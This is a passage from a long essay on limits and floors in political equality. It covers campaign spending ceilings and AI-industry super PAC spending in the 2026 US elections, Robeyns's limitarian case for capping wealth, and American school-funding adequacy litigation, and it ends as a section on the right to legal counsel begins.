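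A spending ceiling also needs timely enforcement. In 2012 Nicolas Sarkozy's campaign for re-election as president of France spent about €43 million, nearly twice the legal limit of €22.5 million. He lost, and a court first convicted him of illegal campaign financing in 2021, four years after the term he sought would have ended.

### AI companies in the 2026 elections

The American elections of November 2026 show how quickly the largest campaign spending can grow when there is no ceiling. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, began in August 2025 with about $100 million in cash and pledges. It favors light regulation of AI and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna are also among its largest donors. A rival network, Public First, favors stronger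 safeguards and has substantial support from the AI company Anthropic.

The two largest AI committees had spent at least $44 million on 40 candidates for Congress by the end of June 2026 (CNBC, 2026). The total for the whole election cycle was $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to a tracker cited in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). A separate count to 20 October, reported in UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*, came to about $78.5 million, of which 74% went to primaries. Its amounts for the two camps add up to only $73 million, so the split between them is less certain than the total.

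These figures leave out money that the groups raised but did not spend on federal candidates. *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), by the Campaign Legal Center, which favours stricter campaign finance rules, puts gifts from AI companies, executives and investors at over $180 million, including gifts to groups that do not disclose their donors. The figures also exclude state elections, which had attracted more than $20 million by August, mostly from Meta and Google, according to a count by the Tech Oversight Project in the Arizona Capitol Times (2026).

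More than a quarter of the federal total went to one contest, the Democratic primary for a House seat in New York City. According to Stan, Leading the Future spent over $8.1 million to defeat Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's law on AI safety, while Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Bores lost by 35% to 39% to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. In the general election, groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. Her opponent called her "Data Center Darline", and she also lost.

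In these two races the side with more AI money behind it lost, much as Amazon's candidates had in Seattle. This is some evidence that money is less decisive than the donors hoped, at least when voters know and dislike its source. It is weak evidence about the power of money in general, because donors often spend most where they expect a close race, and these totals exclude what the candidates raised themselves. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October. Candidates in safe seats would mostly have won anyway, but they may still remember who supported them.

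The spending also bears on Estlund's argument that more input improves debate. The Tech Oversight Project collected over 175 advertisements from AI-funded groups, and researchers told the Arizona Capitol Times that most did not discuss AI as a campaign issue, so voters learned little from them about the policy the donors were paying to influence. Competition between the two networks may have reduced the advantage of each, but both represent people with millions to spend, and their rivalry does not help a candidate whose views on AI appeal to neither.

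A floor could help her, but it would be expensive. With r = 1, the government would have to give a candidate $5 million for a 25% chance against $15 million in opposing spending. Funding two candidates at that level in each of the 435 House districts would cost about $4.4 billion per election. If each side's spending were capped at $1 million, about $333,000 per candidate would give the same chance, for a total of about $290 million. Under *Buckley*, Congress cannot impose that ceiling, and under *Bennett*, it cannot let the grant rise with the opponent's spending. It would have to guess the $15 million in advance and pay $5 million to every candidate, including those who face no opposing spending.

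## Wealth caps as a limit on political power

A spending ceiling covers only campaigns, so a donor who has reached it can still hire lobbyists, buy a newspaper or found a research institute. Ingrid Robeyns (2023), in *Having Too Much*, argues for limiting wealth itself. Her view, which she calls limitarianism, is that it is morally wrong to have surplus money, meaning more resources than a person needs to flourish fully.

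The line concerns the material side of life, such as housing, food, education and transport, and it varies with time and place. Robeyns thinks people in Europe today need to be able to travel a few hundred miles but can flourish without a private jet. She offers limitarianism for the world as it is and as only one part of a theory of justice. Different versions of it can differ on who should get what below the line. One of her two arguments for limitarianism is that surplus money could meet urgent needs, and the other concerns political power.

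### From surplus money to influence

The democratic argument begins with political equality, which Robeyns considers the cornerstone of a free society. She points out that a poor family that spends €100 on politics has €100 less for food. Rich people can spend surplus money without giving up anything they need, so they are more able and more likely to spend it on politics.

Money then turns into influence by four routes, which Robeyns takes from Thomas Christiano:

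- Donations leave politicians indebted to the donor, or at least reluctant to upset him.
- Where candidates need a lot of money to stand, donors help to decide who gets on the ballot.
- Rich people can buy media outlets and pay for lobbyists and think tanks, which shape what voters and officials believe.
- Owners of large firms can threaten to move production abroad if a government carries out a policy that voters have chosen, such as stricter limits on emissions.

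One alternative is to block these routes without limiting fortunes. The philosopher Dean Machin would let the super-rich choose between paying a 100% tax on wealth above a certain level and losing some political rights. Robeyns replies that a billionaire without a vote could still fund a think tank and would still know ministers from school or a club. She concludes that society has a reason to limit fortunes because formal rules cannot prevent this kind of influence.

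The last step is weaker than the others. Rules leave some influence untouched, so they are not enough, but a cap may leave some untouched too. Comparing the two requires looking at how much influence each removes and what drawbacks each has. The British and Brazilian studies of spending ceilings suggest that rules can at least weaken the first two routes. The case for a cap is stronger for the third route, since few governments would want to decide who may fund research or publish opinions.

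### Does policy follow the preferences of the rich?

In 2014 the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared responses to 1,779 survey questions about proposed policies, asked between 1981 and 2002, with what the US government did in the four years after each question was asked. When they estimated each group's effect separately, the preferences of people at the 90th percentile of income and the positions of interest groups had substantial effects on policy, while the preferences of people with average incomes had almost none.

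The two income groups usually wanted the same policies, which makes their effects on policy hard to separate. Suppose they agree on eight issues out of ten and the affluent always get their way. Average citizens then get what they want 80% of the time without having any influence, which the political scientist Peter Enns calls coincidental representation. If the groups instead disagree on four of the ten issues and each wins two, average citizens still get what they want 80% of the time, but they have some influence.

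In 2017 Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien reanalysed the same data and found that the middle and the affluent disagreed on only 185 of the proposals. The affluent got their way on 53% of these and the middle on 47%. The word "oligarchy", which many newspapers used about the original study, therefore looks exaggerated. But these results are still some way from political equality, because people in the middle can usually outvote the top tenth and might expect to win much more than half of these disagreements.

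Lea Elsässer, Svenja Hense and Armin Schäfer later found that German policy also followed the preferences of better-off citizens more closely than those of poorer citizens, although private money matters much less in German campaigns than in American ones. A group can also gain influence through a party without being rich. Markarian and colleagues reported in 2025 that American policy had recently favoured neither white nor Black Americans by much overall, but had favoured white Americans when Republicans governed and Black Americans when Democrats did.

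None of this is direct evidence for a wealth cap. An American household at the 90th percentile earned about $146,000 in 2012, and most such households would fall below any cap that limitarians are likely to propose. If policy follows these households' preferences because they vote more often or resemble legislators, a cap on billionaires would not change that. If policy instead follows the preferences of much richer people, whom surveys rarely reach but who hold similar views, a cap might change a great deal. The data do not show which explanation is right.

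### Where the Dutch say "too rich" begins

Limitarians also need to say where the cap should be. In February 2018, 3,350 members of a representative Dutch panel were invited to complete a survey on this question, archived as *Living standard 2018* (Robeyns 2021), and 2,561 did. Respondents read descriptions of ten families, each richer than the one before, and placed each family on a five-point scale from "just enough" to "extremely rich" (Robeyns, van der Lippe and colleagues 2018, *Are there limits to wealth according to the Dutch?*). The table gives the results for six of the families.

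| Family's possessions | Savings | Respondents who called the family extremely rich |
|---|---|---|
| Villa, two cars | €100,000 | 15.3% |
| Villa, second home in France, two cars | €150,000 | 34.0% |
| The same, with a more expensive car | €200,000 | 47.5% |
| Villa with swimming pool, second home, two cars | €500,000 | 66.6% |
| The same, with a Porsche | €1 million | 82.6% |
| The same | €70 million | 96.5% |

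Fewer than 4% of respondents thought that none of the ten families was extremely rich. The researchers later put a price on the houses, cars and holidays and found that most people set the threshold for extreme wealth between €1 million and €3 million in total, with an average of about €2.2 million. Rich and poor respondents largely agreed. The euro figures may be too high, because respondents were told that a family's savings already included the value of its home and expensive cars. The wording also helped produce the result, because the description of "extremely rich" ended with the statement that no one needs that much luxury.

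Only 5% of the same respondents wanted an upper limit on a person's total wealth, while 80% did not, and 82% saw no problem in extreme riches that people had earned fairly and paid tax on. But 83% thought it a problem for society if extremely rich people have more influence over politicians than other people do. Half thought it undesirable for Jeff Bezos to have $98 billion, and a quarter disagreed.

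So most respondents shared the democratic argument's concern about the political effects of wealth but still opposed a cap on wealth. They may think that laws can keep money out of politics, which Robeyns denies, or that a cap would do too much harm even if laws can't. The survey did not include a question about their reasons.

### A fixed ceiling or a ratio?

Even if people agree on how much wealth a family needs to flourish fully, that amount may have little to do with political power. Tammy Harel Ben-Shahar points out that many people who flourish fully could never fund a think tank, and that a rich man in a poor country may dominate its politics with less than that amount. She compares two societies. In the first, the poor have 5 units of wealth each and the rich have 125. In the second, the poor have 3 and the rich have 75. If people need 100 units to flourish fully, a ceiling at that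 level affects the rich only in the first society, although they have 25 times as much as the poor in both.

The ceiling does little even there. Under the contest formula with r = 1, a poor person's chance of winning against a rich one is about 4% in each society, and cutting the rich person's holding from 125 to 100 raises it to 5%. Limiting the gap to ten to one would raise it to 9% in both. Harel Ben-Shahar therefore prefers a relative ceiling, which lets the rich hold any amount as long as the gap between them and the rest stays within a set limit.

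Robeyns has two objections to relative definitions of riches. If Sweden found oil and gave every citizen €20,000 a year, everyone would be better off, but the number of rich people would stay the same under a definition based on the top tenth. And in a refugee camp where almost nobody owns anything, the owner of a knife may be better off than everyone else without being rich. These are good objections to a definition of riches, but they are much weaker when the subject is power, because the owner of the only knife in a camp may have a great deal of power over the others.

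Other writers agree that the reason for a cap should determine its level. *A Neo-Republican Argument for Limitarianism* would set the cap at the point where wealth starts to give people disproportionate opportunities for political influence. Caranti and Alì (2021), in *The Limits of Limitarianism*, treat extreme wealth and inequality as different problems and say that Robeyns's argument fails to protect political equality. Elsewhere they have suggested a maximum income ratio of 29 to 1 for the United States. Robeyns (2023), in *Why Limitarianism?*, now accepts that the level at which the state takes money away need not be the level at which people flourish fully.

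*Perché limitare l'eccessiva ricchezza individuale?* (Why limit excessive individual wealth?) proposes limiting wealth to a multiple of the median, which stays the same however rich the richest person becomes. A limit based on the average would rise as the largest fortunes grew. A limit based on the poorest household's wealth would forbid all wealth, because many households have no net wealth and any multiple of zero is zero. But a limit based on the median does not protect people far below it.

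A 2016 Israeli law barred senior managers in financial companies from earning more than 35 times the lowest salary in the company, with contract workers included. According to Harel Ben-Shahar, its most notable effect was that contract workers' wages rose, which allowed managers' pay to stay high. Whether a similar rule for wealth would protect people's political influence depends on how wealth affects the contest. If everyone's holdings double under a limit of 20 to 1, a poor person goes from 10 units to 20 and a rich one from 200 to 400. The ratio is unchanged, but the difference grows from 190 to 380, which worsens the poor person's chances in contests decided by the difference.

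### People who act together, and companies

Alexandru Volacu and Adelin-Costin Dumitru object that limiting personal wealth does not secure political equality. They imagine a society in which everyone has exactly €100,000. One woman spends her money on a holiday, while another joins a group of like-minded friends in spending hers on politics and ends up with far more influence.

Timmer replies that political equality forbids greater influence that comes from being richer, and nobody in the example is richer. He adds that a cap is only one measure among several. This is a good reply for a society with equal wealth, but a real cap would leave many people just below it and many others with nothing. If the people near the cap have similar interests and pool their money, they can still outspend everyone else because they are richer.

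A wealth cap makes it harder to turn money into political power. A billionaire who gives away 1% of a €1 billion fortune can put €10 million into a cause without asking anybody. Under a cap of €3 million, 334 people at the limit would each have to give 1% to raise the same amount. They would have to find one another and agree on what they want, and any of them could leave. Small, well-organised groups would probably manage this, but others would not, so a cap makes it less likely that a single person's opinions reshape a country's politics.

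Companies are a more serious gap in the argument. Amazon spent its own money on Seattle's elections, so a ceiling on the wealth of its founder and shareholders would not have stopped it. Nor would a ceiling block the fourth route from money to power. If 100,000 people own a steelworks and none of them is rich, its managers can still threaten to close it when the government tightens the rules on emissions. To limit that power, a government would need rules for companies, such as limits on their political spending or their size.

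### Would a cap cost too much, or add nothing?

Volacu and Dumitru also object that a 100% tax above the line would remove the incentive to earn more. The state would then collect less for people in need, and rich people would have nothing left to give to good causes, such as groups that help build democracy in former dictatorships. They recommend the tax rate that raises the most revenue.

Timmer answers that limitarians can choose other policies. One is a tax that the Italian writer Eugenio Rignano proposed in the early twentieth century, which falls more heavily on inherited wealth each time it passes to a new generation. If the rates were 25% the first time and 75% the second, a man who earned €100 million could leave €75 million to his daughter, but only about €19 million of that would reach her son. The man would still have a reason to work, and the fortune would shrink. However, the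 tax doesn't limit the power of people who made their own fortunes while they are alive.

The objection from incentives is much stronger against the argument from urgent needs than against the democratic one. A tax meant to pay for hospitals fails if it raises no money, but a cap meant to keep anyone from having enough money to dominate politics succeeds even then, because the fortunes no longer exist. *Perché limitare* therefore holds that urgent needs justify only progressive taxation, and that a cap depends on the democratic argument. A society would still have to decide how much lost production to accept for a more equal say in politics.

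Some defenders of large fortunes, such as the economist Greg Mankiw, argue that the rich deserve what they have. *Can businesses flourish in a world with a cap on personal wealth?*, a post on the blog Crooked Timber, answers that talent, family and public infrastructure owe a great deal to luck. The democratic argument does not depend on this answer, because a surgeon may deserve all her earnings without deserving more influence than her patients over who governs them.

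In *The Limits of Limitarianism*, Huseby (2023) argues that other principles serve the values behind limitarianism better. He thinks Robeyns's view is best understood as a combination of sufficientarianism, which covers urgent needs, and an egalitarianism that opposes gaps because of their effects. *The Expressive Injustice of Being Rich* calls this the redundancy objection. Timmer and Robeyns both reply that limitarianism is a guide to policy rather than a complete theory of justice. Harel Ben-Shahar adds that people who reject equality as an ideal can still support a limit on extreme wealth.

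Neither reply refutes Huseby's main point as it applies to power. If a fortune is objectionable because it gives its owner too much influence over others, the underlying concern is the gap between them, and the wealth ceiling is a means of limiting it. The ceiling can still be useful, because a tax office can check whether somebody has more than €10 million far more easily than whether they have too much influence.

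### A floor and a ceiling in one theory

*Sufficiency, Limits, and Multi-Threshold Views* (Hickey 2023) argues that sufficientarians should adopt a ceiling and limitarians a floor. People are then entitled to whatever brings them up to the floor, may hold more than that up to the ceiling, and do wrong by keeping anything above it. Sufficientarians who hold the negative thesis, that distribution above the threshold is irrelevant, seem unable to accept a ceiling. Hickey replies that the thesis applies only once everyone has enough, while limitarianism is about the present world, where billions of people do not.

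He also suggests that a floor may already imply a ceiling. If ten people share 30 units and everyone is entitled to at least 2, nobody can have more than 12, because the other nine must have at least 18 between them. The limit weakens as the total grows. With 1,000 units and the same floor, one person could have 982. With r = 1, someone with 2 units would have a 0.2% chance against that person, compared with 14% against a person with 12.

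A ceiling on power therefore needs another reason, and Hickey gives one. Political power is positional, so when wealth gives some people too much of it, others have too little. Ensuring that everyone has enough power then requires a limit on wealth. For some goods, the floor and the ceiling may be the same amount, as they are with one vote each. Bengtson and Nielsen made the same argument about votes, and both versions have the same weakness. The argument shows that a floor on influence requires some limit, but not that an extra euro, or an extra vote among five million, leaves anyone else with too little.

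Some relational egalitarians describe a similar combination as a corridor between a floor and a ceiling. They add a maximum ratio between the best-off and the worst-off, because people at opposite ends of a wide corridor may still be unable to relate as equals.

### Control of AI systems

Limitarians have written mainly about money, and none seems to have published an argument about who controls AI systems. The closest argument is Robeyns's fourth route from wealth to political power, in which the owners of firms use economic power to defeat democratic decisions. Her example is a polluting factory, but a company could similarly threaten to withdraw an AI system that hospitals and ministries depend on.

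A cap on personal wealth would limit that power only to the extent that it comes from owning shares. If such a company were worth €300 billion and the cap were €3 million, the company would need at least 100,000 owners, none with more than 0.001% of the shares. No founder could control it through personal wealth, but so many small owners would also struggle to act together against the managers. The chief executive might then have more freedom than before to decide what the system does and who may use it, even with a salary well below the cap.

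## School funding: an adequate education for equal citizenship

Spending ceilings and wealth caps restrain people with a great deal of influence. American courts have instead set a minimum, by deciding how much schooling a state owes its children so that they can take part in public life. Since 1989, judges in many states have described what an adequate education includes, and a few have put a price on it. This is the most thoroughly documented attempt to turn a civic threshold into a number.

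### Why Texas won in 1973

American school districts raise much of their money from local property taxes, so districts with valuable property can spend more. In 1968 parents in Edgewood, a poor and mostly Mexican-American district of San Antonio, sued Texas over this. In their case, *San Antonio v. Rodriguez*, the U.S. Supreme Court compared Edgewood with Alamo Heights, the richest district in the area.

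| Per pupil, 1967–68 | Edgewood | Alamo Heights |
|---|---|---|
| Taxable property | $5,960 | over $49,000 |
| Local money beyond the required contribution | $26 | $333 |
| State minimum programme | $222 | $225 |
| Federal money | $108 | $36 |
| Total | $356 | $594 |

Edgewood taxed its property at a higher rate than Alamo Heights and still had 40% less to spend. The parents argued that this violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection.

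The Court rejected their claim in 1973 by five votes to four. Its earlier rulings had protected poor people who went entirely without something, such as a defendant who could not buy the transcript he needed for an appeal, whereas the children of Edgewood had a school, though a worse one. The majority accepted that the Constitution might protect "some identifiable quantum of education" that people need in order to use their other rights, but saw no evidence that Texas provided less than that. Justice Thurgood Marshall dissented, arguing that equal protection concerns unjustified inequality, not minimum amounts. He pointed out in his last footnote (reprinted in Texas Civil Rights Review's *What Would Thurgood Marshall Do?*, 2010) that such claims could still be brought under state constitutions.

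The majority also noted how fast state support was growing. By 1970–71 the minimum programme alone gave Edgewood $356 per pupil, as much as its entire budget three years before, but it gave Alamo Heights $491. Alamo Heights received more because Texas based the payments on guaranteed teachers' salaries, which were higher for experienced and better-qualified teachers, and Alamo Heights employed more of them. Over those three years Edgewood's payment rose by 60%, while the difference between the two districts' payments grew from $3 to $135.

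### Seven capacities in Kentucky

The first successful lawsuits under state constitutions still demanded equality. In California's *Serrano v. Priest*, the courts limited the gap itself, ordering the state to reduce spending differences caused by property wealth to less than $100 per pupil.

Many state constitutions also promise "efficient" or "thorough" schools, and lawyers began to argue that a state breaks this promise when its schools are too poor, whatever other schools have. In Kentucky, as Education Week (1989) reported, 66 districts with little taxable property won a 5–2 ruling against the state's whole system of running and paying for schools. According to the Kentucky Supreme Court's *Rose v. The Council for Better Education, Inc* (1989), an adequate education gives every child enough of seven things:

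- skill in speaking and writing to function in a complex and rapidly changing civilisation
- knowledge of economic, social and political systems to make informed choices
- understanding of government to follow the issues that affect the community, state and nation
- self-knowledge, and knowledge of physical and mental health
- grounding in the arts to appreciate one's own cultural heritage
- preparation for further training, academic or vocational, to choose a life's work intelligently
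- academic or vocational skill to compete favourably with pupils in surrounding states

The last item is a relative threshold. If Ohio and Tennessee improve their schools, a Kentucky pupil who has learned as much as before may no longer meet it. The second and third items, which concern citizenship most directly, do not mention competitors.

The court left it to the legislature to decide how much of each capacity was sufficient and what it would cost. According to Trimble and Forsaith's *Achieving Equity and Excellence in Kentucky Education*, the reform act Kentucky passed in 1990 significantly raised state funding and held schools to high academic standards. Courts in several other states borrowed the list of capacities.

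### Competent voters and jurors in New York

In *Campaign for Fiscal Equity v. State* (1995), New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, held that the state owes children a "sound basic education", one that prepares them to vote and serve on a jury.

At trial, Justice Leland DeGrasse considered the DNA evidence and statistics that jurors may have to weigh and the complicated ballot proposals that voters may have to judge. In 2001 he concluded that people need high school skills for this and that New York City's schools did not provide them. An appeals court reversed him the next year, reasoning that someone who reads at an eighth- or ninth-grade level (about age 14) can follow a newspaper and sit on a jury. In 2003 the Court of Appeals sided with DeGrasse and required a meaningful high school education.

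Three courts therefore applied one civic standard and got answers several school years apart. The standard is less absolute than it looks, because the difficulty of a juror's task depends partly on other people. Whether a juror understands a graph does not depend on how well the other jurors read, but if a company hires better statisticians to present its side, jurors need to know more to notice what is wrong with the presentation.

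The courts then had to decide how much money the standard required. A panel of referees recommended an extra $5.63 billion a year for New York City's schools, but in 2006 the Court of Appeals required only $1.93 billion, because the state had produced a reasonable estimate of that size. The legislature adopted a new formula in 2007 but did not fully fund it until 2023, after pupils who started school in 2007 had graduated.

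### $7,356.01 in New Hampshire

New Hampshire's constitution calls knowledge and learning "essential to the preservation of a free government". The state's highest court held in 1993 that this obliges the state to guarantee every child an adequate education. The legislature defines adequacy by eleven subjects, including civics, mathematics and computer science. The state pays districts a base amount for each pupil, which was $4,100 from July 2023, and more for pupils who are poor, are learning English or need special education.

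Eighteen districts sued over the base amount. Judge David Ruoff heard the case and added up what a school needs to teach the eleven subjects. The New Hampshire Supreme Court's *Contoocook Valley Sch. Dist. v. State* (2025) lists his costs, grouped here:

| Item | Cost per pupil |
|---|---|
| Teachers | $3,981.01 |
| Principals, nurses, counsellors and other staff | $1,195.00 |
| Teaching materials, technology and staff training | $430.00 |
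| Buildings and transport | $1,750.00 |
| Total | $7,356.01 |

The exact total depends on a good deal of judgement. Ruoff began with the state's limits of 25 pupils per class for the youngest children and 30 for the rest. He then cut both by a quarter, on the assumption that teachers can spend at most 75% of the day teaching because they need time for lunch and preparation. This assumption adds about $995 per pupil.

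Ruoff made cautious choices throughout to leave the decision to the legislature, and he did not claim that $7,356.01 was enough. The Rockingham Superior Court's *Order on the Merits* (2023) describes the true cost as likely much higher. The figure is a lower bound on the sufficiency threshold, and a court can set such a bound without knowing exactly how much funding is enough.

In July 2025 the state's Supreme Court upheld the figure by three votes to two. A different majority of three reversed Ruoff's order that the state pay it immediately, ruling that he had given too little weight to the legislature's control of spending. Immediate payment would have cost over $500 million a year. By law the base amount rises by 2% a year. At that rate it would take about 29 years to get from the $4,182 paid at the time of the ruling to $7,356.01, which would by then buy much less.

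Critics say the ruling ignores what schools spend. *An excellent public education answer is already here*, an opinion piece in NH Business Review, puts average spending at $22,189 per pupil and says that no district spent less than $15,000. By these figures, schools spent far more than $4,100 per pupil. But the constitutional duty falls on the state, and local property taxes cover 61.7% of the cost, according to a funding campaign's figures in the Monadnock Ledger-Transcript. The justice who wrote the lead opinion observed that the districts had alleged harm to taxpayers but not to children. The dispute was therefore mainly about who must guarantee the minimum. If the state paid more, towns could cut their own taxes and leave the schools with little extra.

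The guarantee has proved weak. In January 2026, lawmakers voted against raising the amount (NHPR 2026, *NH News Recap*). Republicans proposed to redefine an adequate education as a duty that the state shares with local districts (NHPR 2026, *New Hampshire education funding is already adequate, Republican bill asserts*). In August the attorney general went further and asked the Supreme Court to overturn the 1990s rulings that created the duty (Dewitt 2026, *New Hampshire appeals Claremont decisions in school funding case*). He made the request in a related case about the state's total aid. That case was still pending in mid-October, when five members of a former education funding commission filed a brief defending the rulings (Rayno 2026, *New Brief in Rand Case Urges Supreme Court to Uphold Claremont*).

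A New Hampshire law also requires every community to vote in November 2026 and again in 2028 on whether to cap growth in school spending at the rate of inflation, according to NHPR's *Ayotte signs bill to put local school tax cap question* (2026). The president of a teachers' union said this "locks in" existing disparities. She is right about the arithmetic. If one district spends $15,000 per pupil and another $30,000, and both grow by 3%, the ratio stays at two to one and the difference rises by $450. If only the poorer district adopts the cap, the ratio can grow too, as it can under any limit that applies to only one side.

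North Carolina's floor did not last as long. In 2022, in a lawsuit begun in 1994, the state's Supreme Court ordered the legislature to transfer $1.75 billion to give children a "sound, basic education". Elections then changed the court's majority, and the new majority reversed the order in April 2026, as WFAE's *N.C. Supreme Court reverses Leandro ruling, previous school spending plans* (2026) reports.

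### Lists of what a citizen needs

Elizabeth Anderson's standard for shares, the capabilities that people need to function as equal citizens, offers a theory for such rulings. In her 1999 article she groups these capabilities into three sets:

- **As a human being:** getting food, shelter and medical care, moving freely, and thinking about one's own ends and how to reach them.
- **As a participant in production:** developing one's talents through education, choosing an occupation, and receiving fair value for one's work.
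- **As a citizen:** voting, speaking freely, associating with others, and using public places without shame.

People need only some of these in equal amounts. Every citizen should have the same number of votes. But Anderson says that standing as an equal in American civil society requires literacy in English, not the ability to interpret obscure literary theory.

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum proposes a longer list of capabilities that a life worthy of human dignity requires. The list is life; bodily health; bodily integrity; senses, imagination and thought; emotions; practical reason; affiliation; relations with other species; play; and control over one's environment, including by taking part in politics. Like Axelsen and Nielsen, she wants everyone to be above a separate threshold for each capability. She thinks only equal political, religious and civil liberties are adequate, because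 unequal voting rights place some people below others. For property, having enough seems appropriate to her, rather than having an equal share. She leaves the choice between equality and enough to be settled case by case for other capabilities.

Nielsen and Axelsen (2017), in *Capabilitarian Sufficiency*, look for the principle behind these judgements. They sort capabilities by how positional they are:

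| Capabilities | Examples | What counts as enough |
|---|---|---|
| For physical needs | Health, housing, physical security | A decent level, whatever others have |
| For human agency | Education, critical thought, work | A sufficient level, and no outside pressure that stops people from using it |
| For social life | Political influence, status | A more or less equal share |

They call the middle group "quasi-positional", because only part of the value of, say, an education depends on what others have.

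Schools are hard to place in this scheme. Courts in Kentucky and New York valued education largely because people need it for political influence, which is in the bottom row and requires nearly equal shares. The more a neighbour's better education reduces a person's own political influence, the closer to equal their schooling must be for both to have enough for citizenship.

### Does a civic threshold restrain the top?

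Anderson and the philosopher Debra Satz each defended adequacy in 2007, and both set a demanding standard. Anderson argues that judges, officials and managers need technical knowledge, an understanding of the lives of everyone they serve, and a desire to serve them. Leaders drawn from one class or race will lack some of these qualities, so she thinks schools should mix children from different groups. She also thinks every child with the interest and potential should get an education that prepares them to succeed at a four-year college. Once schools meet these requirements, she would let richer families and districts spend more.

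Satz ties the threshold more closely to what others have. She holds that some people's education can be so superior that it makes everyone else second-class citizens. Her minimum therefore depends on how good the best schools are, so a state cannot calculate it as Ruoff did, by adding up the cost of teachers and buses without looking at the richest districts.

In 2006, the lawyer William Koski and the philosopher Rob Reich argued against adequacy on the grounds that much of education's value is positional, meaning that it depends on how much education other people have. If a state guarantees only a minimum, richer districts can pull ahead, and the schooling of the children left behind becomes worth less. Koski and Reich therefore saw the move from equity to adequacy as a retreat.

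Suppose a college has 100 places and two schools each have 100 applicants. All the applicants have reached level 60, which is enough to succeed there, so each school gets about half the places. One school then raises its pupils to level 80. The other school's pupils still meet Anderson's standard, but none of them gets in. Raising them to 75 would not help. The state would have to bring them up to 80, hold the first school back, create another 100 places, or make the college choose among qualified applicants by lot. The last two remedies reduce the effect of the gap in schooling without narrowing it.

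Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift replied to Anderson and Satz in 2009. They agree that adequacy matters, sometimes more than equality, but argue that it cannot be the only principle, because it is unfair for a child's prospects in the competition for good jobs to depend on the parents' social class. Suppose every child has reached the threshold and a state spends its surplus on the schools of the rich. Brighouse and Swift can object that this is unfair, while a defender of adequacy must first show that it damages citizenship. They also accept that a society may tolerate some unfairness if it benefits the worst off.

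The complaint succeeds against Anderson, who is willing to accept some such unfairness. It has less force against Satz, whose threshold already depends on how much those at the top have. But she gives no figure for how large a gap creates second-class citizens. Deveaux counts both Anderson and Satz among the revisers of sufficientarianism. She credits them with showing that funding gaps that follow racial lines and deepen segregation are always incompatible with equal citizenship, a test that is easier to apply than a ratio.

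Most of this argument concerns jobs and college places. Whether civic skills are also positional is partly an empirical question, which Norman Nie, Jane Junn and Kenneth Stehlik-Barry studied in *Education and Democratic Citizenship in America* (1996). They wanted to explain why Americans had become much better educated without voting more. They found that tolerance and knowledge of democratic principles depend on how much education a person has, while political activity depends on having more education than other people, because education gives access to influential social networks. John Helliwell and Robert Putnam later disputed the finding about political activity, with evidence that higher average education does not reduce individuals' participation.

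If Nie and his colleagues are right, a fixed standard of schooling can make people competent jurors, who mainly need understanding, but it cannot ensure that they have political influence, because access to officials is scarce and people with more schooling keep their advantage when everyone's schooling improves by the same amount.

### What the reforms achieved

Researchers have measured the effects of funding reforms by comparing children who went to school before and after a reform, in districts that gained more or less money. Courts and legislatures decided when each reform began, so researchers are less likely to mistake the effect of something else, such as ambitious parents, for the effect of money.

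Kirabo Jackson, Rucker Johnson and Claudia Persico (2016) followed Americans born between 1955 and 1985. They estimated that spending 10% more per pupil throughout twelve years of school led to 0.31 more years of education, about 7% higher wages and a fall of 3.2 percentage points in the yearly rate of adult poverty. For children from poor families, poverty fell by about six points. Christopher Candelaria and Kenneth Shores examined court-ordered reforms from 1990 onwards. Seven years after a reform, in the poorest quarter of districts, spending had risen by about 12% and graduation rates by roughly 7 to 12 percentage points.

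The average effect across studies is smaller. Jackson and Claire Mackevicius combined the results of 31 studies and found that an extra $1,000 per pupil for four years raised test scores by about 0.03 standard deviations and college attendance by 2.8 percentage points. That rise in scores moves a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 51st.

Sheila Murray, William Evans and Robert Schwab (1998) found that successful lawsuits between the early 1970s and the early 1990s cut inequality in spending within states by 19% to 34%. States did this by raising spending in the poorest districts and leaving it unchanged in the richest, even though many of the lawsuits had demanded equality. Equity and adequacy rulings often led to the same policy.

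Gaps between rich and poor children were harder to narrow. Julien Lafortune, Jesse Rothstein and Diane Whitmore Schanzenbach (2018) found that after reforms in the adequacy period, test scores in low-income districts gradually rose relative to those in high-income districts. But they found no clear narrowing of the statewide gap between poor and better-off pupils, because many poor children live outside poor districts and many better-off children live in them. Suppose 40% of a state's poor children and 25% of its other children attend the districts that gain money. If scores there rise by 0.1 standard deviations, the average gap shrinks by only 0.015 standard deviations.

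In California, the state's highest court limited the gap directly. After its *Serrano* rulings, spending became much more equal across districts. In 1978 voters passed Proposition 13, which capped property taxes, and spending per pupil fell from above the national average to well below it by the mid-1990s. The economist William Fischel argued that *Serrano* helped cause the vote for Proposition 13, because residents of rich districts could no longer buy better schools with their own taxes. Other researchers dispute this. Whether or not he is right, limiting the gap between districts did not prevent the state's spending from falling below the national average.

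Neither kind of rule covers what parents buy privately. Greg Duncan and Richard Murnane report that the richest fifth of American families spent about $3,500 per child on books, lessons, camps and other extras in 1972–73 and about $8,900 in 2005–06, adjusted for inflation. Spending by the poorest fifth rose from about $800 to $1,300. Poor children therefore received more than before, but the ratio between the two groups grew from roughly four to one to nearly seven to one. Even Brighouse and Swift would not equalise everything that passes from parents to children. They defend bedtime stories as part of a close family life, but deny that parents have a similar claim to buy an elite private education.

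## Lawyers: adequate counsel and equality of arms

The value of legal help depends more directly on what others have than the value of schooling does. A child can learn to read however good the schools are in the next district, but a lawyer nearly always works against another lawyer. Courts have set minimum standards for legal help in two ways. American judges ask whether a criminal defendant's lawyer did a competent job. Judges applying the European principle of equality of arms ask whether a party was at a substantial disadvantage against their opponent, which is a relative threshold.

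### A competent lawyer, whoever is on the other side

In *Gideon v. Wainwright* (1963), the US Supreme Court ruled that states must provide a lawyer for people accused of serious crimes who cannot afford one. The Court reasoned partly by comparison, noting that governments hire lawyers to prosecute and that defendants with money hire lawyers to defend them. It took this as a sign that lawyers in criminal courts are "necessities, not luxuries".

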